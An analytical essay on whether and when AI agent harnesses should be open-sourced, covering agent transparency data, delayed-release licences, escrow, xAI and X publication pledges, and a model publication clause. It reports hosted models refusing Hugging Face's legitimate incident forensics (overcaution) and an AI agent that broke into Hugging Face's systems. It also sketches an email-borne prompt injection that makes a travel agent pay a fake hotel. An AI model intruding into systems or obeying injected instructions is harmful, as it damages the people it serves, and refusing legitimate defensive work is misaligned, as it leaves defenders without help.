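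A person affected by an agent's action first has to know which agent acted. Gertler and colleagues note that this means identifying both the model and the harness, since the two together produced the action. The AI Agent Index, compiled by Staufer and colleagues, found that 21 of its 30 agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Only seven published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them. The index's *Further Details* adds that responsibility is divided among the model's supplier, the company that builds the agent and the business that uses it, so none of them is clearly answerable. Publishing a harness doesn't solve that, but it would make it easier to see which company had set which rule.

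The Index also shows that publishing code and publishing safety information are separate practices. Its latest edition covers the end of 2025, before OpenClaw became popular and before xAI opened Grok Build. Seven of the 30 agents it covers had an open harness or framework: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER. Across all 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields, and no published results from internal safety tests for 25 agents.

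Claude Code, a closed agent, was the only one with information in all eight safety fields. Of the seven open agents, only Codex had a safety report on the agent itself and not just its model. MobileAgent and n8n were both open but had no documented way for users to stop the agent while it was working. The Index recorded only what companies had made public and didn't test the agents, so a missing entry doesn't prove that an agent lacks the safeguard. Still, someone reading MobileAgent's code might work out how to stop it, while a customer of a closed agent with no documentation would have to ask the company.

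### A version the operator controls

People who run agents also have a reason to want the source, because a hosted service can refuse a job, change without notice or close. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, met such a refusal after an AI agent broke into part of its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first gave the records of the attack, more than 17,000 events, to hosted models. The suppliers' safety filters blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. None of the stolen credentials in the records had to leave the company.

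Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. It also reported that OpenAI said its own models, including one it had not yet released, had driven the intrusion.

This is strong evidence that a defender can need a model that no supplier can switch off or filter. However, it supports releasing open weights and doesn't directly support publishing a harness, because Hugging Face at first lacked a model that would not refuse its requests. A supplier could also have prevented the refusals by approving trusted security teams in advance, although the records would still have left the company. Hugging Face also has more computers and expertise than most victims of an attack. In its own report, it says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and recommends that defenders have a capable model ready before they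 need it.

Keeping the weights private didn't protect Hugging Face from the unreleased model, because OpenAI was running it. Not publishing an agent limits who can run it, but the owner's copy can still do damage.

An investigator who has to change models overnight needs a harness that works with more than one. OpenClaw lets users choose the model and keep their data on their own devices. In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger gives this as a main reason for building it. A published travel harness could offer the same to a law firm whose clients' emails mustn't leave its servers. The firm would connect a private model and its own airline accounts. It would also have to install fixes itself, and the old copies of OpenClaw suggest that many operators won't.

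### Faults that need no attacker

Secrecy can help only against faults that somebody has to find and exploit. An agent also has faults that do damage without an attacker, such as a badly written instruction that makes it confuse two dates. Suppose the travel agent makes 2,000 bookings a day and gets one in 500 wrong, or four a day. If the company takes 60 days to notice, 240 customers will have a wrong booking. If an outsider reading the prompt would have spotted the mistake after 20 days, only 80 would. A chatbot that only suggested flights might make the same mistake just as often, but many customers would notice the date before they paid.

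Autonomy therefore makes both kinds of fault more harmful, but it is a reason to delay release only where attackers are the bigger worry. The travel company has that worry about its payment and log-in code, so it should have that code audited before releasing it. Its prompt and hotel-ranking rules are more likely to go wrong on their own than through an attack, so it has less reason to withhold them. The main danger of releasing an agent built to break into networks is that a stranger could misuse a working copy, and repairing every flaw in it would increase that danger.

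People affected by an action often can't wait for either release. If the travel agent cancels 30 rooms at a small hotel by mistake, the owner needs an explanation that afternoon. The company can send the log entries for those bookings and the rule that allowed the cancellation without publishing any code.

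## How can a promise to publish later be made to hold?

The travel company makes money from being the only business that can run its agent, and it also decides when the source is ready to publish. Even honest managers could keep putting off publication, because there is nearly always another repair to finish, and that repair will seem more important to a manager who would lose revenue by publishing.

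Commey describes this conflict for AI labs that hold model weights. A lab's payoff is U = π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm from its release policy, and χ is the share of that harm the lab bears. A lab that keeps control of a model keeps the subscription revenue, the usage data and the customers who depend on it, whether or not the delay protects anyone. But a lab can also gain by releasing too soon, because release may win it users, undercut a rival's paid product or make its design the standard, while misuse harms other people.

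The same motives apply to an agent's code. Suppose keeping the travel agent's source private prevents €60,000 of theft in the first month, and half as much each month after that as the company makes repairs. Meanwhile, customers lose €10,000 a month because they can't inspect the agent. Counting only those two effects, the company should wait three months, since a fourth would prevent only €7,500 of theft. But if the company earns €20,000 a month from keeping the source private and bears none of its customers' loss, it makes the most money by never publishing. If publishing would instead bring in €40,000 a month and the company bears a tenth of the theft losses, it makes the most by publishing today.

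### Schedules, events and conditions

Schoen and colleagues found three types of delayed open source publication, in which a developer deploys software under a proprietary licence and plans to open the source later. In the first, the source opens after a fixed period. In the second, it opens when an expected event occurs, such as a new version coming out and the previous one becoming open source. In the third, it opens only if a condition is met, such as the developer finding enough funding, and that may never happen. Schoen and colleagues warn that intended releases of this third type don't always happen, but they don't count how many didn't.

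A condition can still be fairly firm if outsiders can see whether it has been met. North Road, which makes a mapping tool called SLYR, promised to open each part of the code exactly six months after sponsorship for that part reached a published target. Sponsors could follow the total on the company's website and work out the date. They would have no similar measure to follow if the promise were to publish "when the code is secure".

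The survey's earliest example is Ghostscript, a program that prepares documents for printing. Around 1998 its author, L. Peter Deutsch, began releasing new versions under a licence that banned commercial redistribution, then releasing them under the GPL about a year later. Deutsch wanted companies that built Ghostscript into paid products to help fund its development. Somebody had to make each GPL release by hand, so users depended on the developer to keep doing it.

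Ghostscript's makers kept releasing the old versions, but dropped the delay in 2006 because it did little for their income. Most of their paying customers built the program into devices and paid to avoid the GPL's requirement to share source code. Those customers had about as much reason to pay if the GPL version came out on the same day as the commercial one. Users had apparently been waiting a year for each version with little benefit to the company. A developer that delays release for commercial reasons should therefore check from time to time whether the delay still earns anything.

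The makers of KDE, a free desktop for Linux, got a stronger promise. They had built KDE on Qt, a library owned by one company, Trolltech, and worried about depending on it. The original agreement let a separate body, the KDE Free Qt Foundation, release Qt under a permissive licence if Trolltech substantially stopped developing it for more than a year. Later contracts required an open-source version within 12 months of any proprietary one.

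The foundation never had to use this right. Qt changed hands several times, and its owners generally did more than the contracts required, so the case can't show how well the right would have worked in a dispute. But unlike Ghostscript's arrangement, this one let somebody other than the owner act if the owner didn't. It also bound later owners, who had made no promises to KDE's users.

### Licences with a date in them

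A developer can also write a later switch to open source into the licence. MariaDB did this in 2016 with the Business Source License, which has blanks for a change date and the open-source licence that will apply from then on. Until the change date, anyone can read and modify the code but needs further permission to use it in production (for real work rather than testing). On that date, the open-source licence takes effect automatically. For its MaxScale software, MariaDB chose a switch to the GPL after four years.

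Of the 16 well-known projects in the survey that use this licence, seven, including MaxScale, set the change four years after each release. The others set it between two and five years after. The survey also mentions searchcode-server, a code-search program with a similar licence. Its developer stopped working on it in 2020, but the whole program now appears to be under the GPL.

Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, used the Business Source License for several years and then wrote its own. In *Introducing the Functional Source License*, Sentry complains that four years is so long in software that "It almost might as well be 100 years". The new licence changes to one of two permissive licences after two years, and until then bans only uses that compete with the developer's products. It also drops the older licence's blank for special permissions, which had made each company's version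 different and forced lawyers to review them one by one.

Sentry has an interest in praising this approach, and it also paid for the Open Source Initiative's survey. Still, *Now's The Time For Delayed Open Source* (Whitacre, 2024) argues that the date lets a product survive if the company doesn't, which matters to users of any hosted service. Whitacre also reports that outsiders contributed about 3.4% of the changes to Sentry's code after it adopted a delay, about the same share as before. That may not hold for projects that rely more on volunteers, since Sentry's own staff have always written nearly all of its code.

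These licences set a separate date for each version. If the travel company set a two-year term and released a new version every month, the newest open version would always be two years old. Customers could read how the agent had handled their mail two years earlier. But if they ran that version, they would lack two years of security repairs, which would still be under the restrictive licence.

The licence also doesn't stop a company from choosing different terms for its next version. When HashiCorp moved its infrastructure tool Terraform from an open-source licence to the Business Source License in 2023, users copied the last open version and continued it as OpenTofu, with several corporate sponsors. Knowing that users might do this discourages a company from breaking its promise. But the travel agent's customers can't copy the code, because they have never had it.

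Timed licences have a more basic problem as a security measure. Both licences assume that the public can read the source from the first day, and restrict only what people may do with it. A ban on production use won't deter a thief looking for a hole in the payment rules. If the travel company instead keeps its harness private under such a licence, then on the change date everyone gains permission to use files that nobody outside the company has. A timed licence can hold a company to a commercial delay, but a company that needs secrecy while it makes repairs has to find another way to commit itself to publishing later.

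### Source held by a third party

Source escrow is the usual way to back a promise about code that has to stay private. The developer gives a copy of the source to a third party, called an escrow agent, under a contract that says when the agent must hand it over. Businesses that depend on a small supplier have long used escrow, usually to get the source if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

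An ordinary escrow contract gives the code to one customer for its own use. For a public release, the travel company would have to instruct the agent to publish the code and sign an open-source licence in advance permitting it to do so. The company should also get legal advice on whether the arrangement would survive its bankruptcy, because whoever takes over a failed company may want to sell the code as a private asset.

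A deposit can be useless if the company deposits the first version but not later ones, or leaves out a file needed to build the system. The escrow agent should therefore receive every deployed version and compare its hash with the one the company has published. Once or twice a year, somebody should try to build the system from the deposit alone. Escrow adds another place from which the code could leak, so the deposit should contain no live credentials.

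| Arrangement | What opens the source | Who has to act | Can the public read the code before then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostscript's practice | A version reaching about a year old | The developer, every time | Yes |
| The Qt agreement | Development stopping for more than a year | An independent foundation | Yes |
| Business Source and Functional Source licences | A date in the licence | Nobody | Yes |
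| Escrow with instructions to publish | Dates and events in the contract | The escrow agent | No |
| A public pledge | The developer's own decision | The developer | Usually not |

### What xAI and X promised

AI developers mostly use the arrangement in the last row. In August 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had opened its Grok 2.5 model and wrote that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months", according to The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025). The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* records that xAI released Grok 2.5's weights under its own community licence, without the training code. Grok 2.5 therefore has open weights but isn't open source by the definitions used here.

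The open-source release of Grok 3 was due around the end of February 2026. Early that month, Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would open-source it. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treated this as fulfilling the pledge, though he had only repeated it. xAI doesn't seem to have released the weights since. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* lists the model's weights as closed, and *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, describes the model as still unreleased a year after the pledge. The forum summary is weak evidence, but it agrees with Epoch's listing.

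Nobody outside xAI could do anything about the missed date, because xAI had made its pledge without specifying a licence or conditions, or giving anyone else a copy. xAI may have had a good reason to wait, but it hadn't promised to give one. Other developers also have outstanding promises, since a chart in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category for models with "Weights promised, not shipped".

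Musk's social network X has made several promises about the code that chooses which posts people see. This code is more like the travel agent's harness than Grok's weights are, because it is part of a hosted service that changes all the time. X published code in 2023 and promised regular updates, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, writes that the release was partial and the updates didn't come.

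On 10 January 2026 Musk made a much more precise promise. Within seven days, X would publish all the code that recommends ordinary posts and advertisements, and it would repeat this every four weeks with notes for developers. The code came out on 20 January, three days late. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) found no advertising code in it, no trained weights, and no figures for how much a like or a reply counts. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers also thought the code did little to explain how X works.

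X then missed the four-week schedule. Updates were due on 17 February, 17 March, 14 April and 12 May. The first major update, which added a version of the ranking pipeline that outsiders could run, is dated 15 May in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). A copy of the repository from after that update has three entries in its change history, which suggests that X had published few if any smaller updates before it.

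The next large release came on 13 August. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that X added the code that limits a post's visibility, along with a tool that shows users any such limits on their own accounts. The release also included the missing figures for likes and replies. Slashdot, quoting TechCrunch, puts the codebase at 10 to 15 times its earlier size. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that some researchers, whom X didn't name, had seen the code beforehand.

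So X published two major updates in a period when its schedule called for seven. The August release was much better than the January one, and people who want to understand the system may prefer fewer, more thorough releases. But they can't assume that the published code is the code now running. In October Musk announced two more changes to the algorithm, according to *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* in Tom's Guide, and readers can't learn how those work from the August code.

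In July Musk had also promised to make the "entire codebase of X open source, with no exceptions" once X had finished reviewing it for security vulnerabilities. Outside reviewers would check that the published code was the code in use, which is one of the hardest things to establish about a hosted service. But the promise to publish has no date, and X decides when the review is finished, so nobody can show that X has broken it. Cal.com's hope of returning to open source "one day" is no easier to enforce.

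xAI had made no promise about Grok Build, but it published the harness a day after users discovered the directory uploads. Willison (2026) found the remains of the upload code in it, apparently disabled. Embarrassment got that source published faster than a pledge did for Grok 3, but customers can't plan around a company's next embarrassment.

### Why a date or a condition isn't enough

If a company promises to publish its source code by a fixed date, anyone can check whether it has done so, and a court or an escrow agent can act if it hasn't, without understanding the code. But when the company sets the date, it doesn't know what its inspectors will later find. If they find a serious vulnerability the week before, a promise that specifies only a date still requires the company to publish the code and expose the vulnerability.

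A condition avoids this because it depends on the state of the code. But somebody has to judge that state, and if the developer does, each postponement looks reasonable by itself. Suppose the code is reviewed every 60 days, and an honest company has a 70% chance of passing each review, while a company that is stalling has a 20% chance because it keeps putting off the work. A customer who at first thinks the two equally likely should put the chance of stalling at 73% after one failed review (0.8/1.1), and at 98% after four in a row, which takes about eight months.

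We can also use these invented figures to decide how many extensions to allow. An honest company would fail four reviews in a row less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008), so it would rarely need more than three extensions. If honest companies passed only half of their reviews, about 6% would need more than three, and the promise would need a rule for those cases.

### A clause for the travel agent

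The travel company can combine a date, a set of conditions and an escrow agent. Suppose it announces the following terms on 1 March 2027:

1. The company will publish the harness under the Apache 2.0 licence on 1 June 2027 if it has met the five conditions that can stop the release. The terms list a test for each.
2. An outside assessor decides whether the agent has passed. The company can't publish any earlier without the assessor's approval.
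3. If a condition fails, the assessor may extend the date by up to 60 days, at most three times. A flaw that the company has known about for more than 30 days doesn't justify an extension.
4. Within a week of any extension, the company publishes the reason, the work that remains and the parts it will release anyway.
5. The latest date is 28 November 2027. If the agent still has a serious flaw, the company switches off the affected function in its own service and publishes.
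6. An escrow agent holds the current source and a signed licence. It publishes on the due date unless the assessor has sent it an extension in writing.

The second term guards against publishing too soon, which the company might want to do if a rival had just launched an open agent. It works only if the assessor is free to say no. The company could let a customers' group choose the assessor from three candidates, and could pay the whole fee into escrow at the start so that the amount doesn't depend on the answer.

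The fifth term is possible because the company runs the service itself. For example, it can require customers to confirm every payment, so that a flaw allowing unconfirmed payments would be of little use to a thief who reads the code. The other conditions need fallbacks too. If somebody finds customers' emails in old versions of the code, the company publishes a checked copy of the current version without the history. If it can't spare engineers to answer reports, it pays an outside firm to do so.

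A developer that publishes model weights has no such fallback, because switching something off in its hosted service wouldn't affect the copies other people have downloaded. Setting a deadline for publishing dangerous weights would therefore be a mistake. The developer could instead promise to decide by a set date and to publish the test results and its reasons, whatever it decides.

Some events should reopen the decision before the date arrives. For weights, Commey suggests reopening it after a new foreign release, a large fall in the cost of running such models, evidence that people are removing the safeguards, or the developer's failure to deploy protections it had promised. Commey would also tie a defenders' head start to specific results, such as tested repairs and help for organisations that couldn't install them alone.

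If the harness's source leaks, waiting protects very little, so the assessor should bring the publication date forward. If the company adds a tool or changes the rented model, the inspectors have to repeat the affected tests. If the company closes the service, its own customers no longer need the source kept secret, and the escrow agent should publish it. The survey includes a small precedent for this, the Poké Classic Framework, whose licence becomes open-source if the original developer stops running a service based on the code.

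The company should put these terms in its contracts with customers, because a post on its website may give nobody the right to enforce them. It could also promise customers refunds for any delay that the assessor hasn't approved. If 1,000 customers each pay €30 a month and get a full refund for every month of unapproved delay, the company loses €30,000 a month, more than the €20,000 it earned from exclusivity in the earlier example.

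### A flaw on the day before

Suppose that on the afternoon of 31 May an inspector uses only an email to get the AI agent to pay a fake hotel without the customer's confirmation. The escrow agent is due to publish the source the next morning. The company can stop all unconfirmed payments within the hour, which protects its customers for the moment. But the assessor needs two or three days to reproduce the attack and find out which files it involves, and the sixth term requires the source to be published before then.

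So the clause also needs to let the company call one five-day hold per due date without the assessor's approval, as long as it announces the hold publicly. If the assessor hasn't granted an extension by the end of the fifth day, the escrow agent publishes. Five days of exclusivity are worth about €3,300 to the company, too little to make a false alarm attractive.

In this case the assessor confirms the flaw on 3 June and extends the date to 31 July. The company announces that an email can trigger a payment, without describing the attack, and releases the hotel-ranking code and the tool definitions straight away. The assessor should first check that those files don't reveal the attack. The engineers repair the payment code by mid-June, and the inspectors try the same attack and several variations on the new version. The company then releases the rest of the harness before the 60 days are up.

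A company that wanted to stall could hold back known flaws and claim to have just discovered one the day before each deadline. The 30-day rule is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the assessor can see the company's internal flaw reports with their original dates. If an engineer noticed the problem in March and was told to say nothing about it, the rule would fail unless the engineer could go to the assessor directly.

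If the inspector makes the same discovery on 27 November, the company has no extensions left. It can still call the five-day hold, which gives the assessor time to check that unconfirmed payments are off. The escrow agent then publishes the harness, with the flaw still in it, on 3 December. Strangers who install it get a copy with payments switched off by default and a warning about the flaw. The company's own customers have to confirm every payment until the engineers finish the repair, and their complaints will give the company a good reason to finish it quickly.
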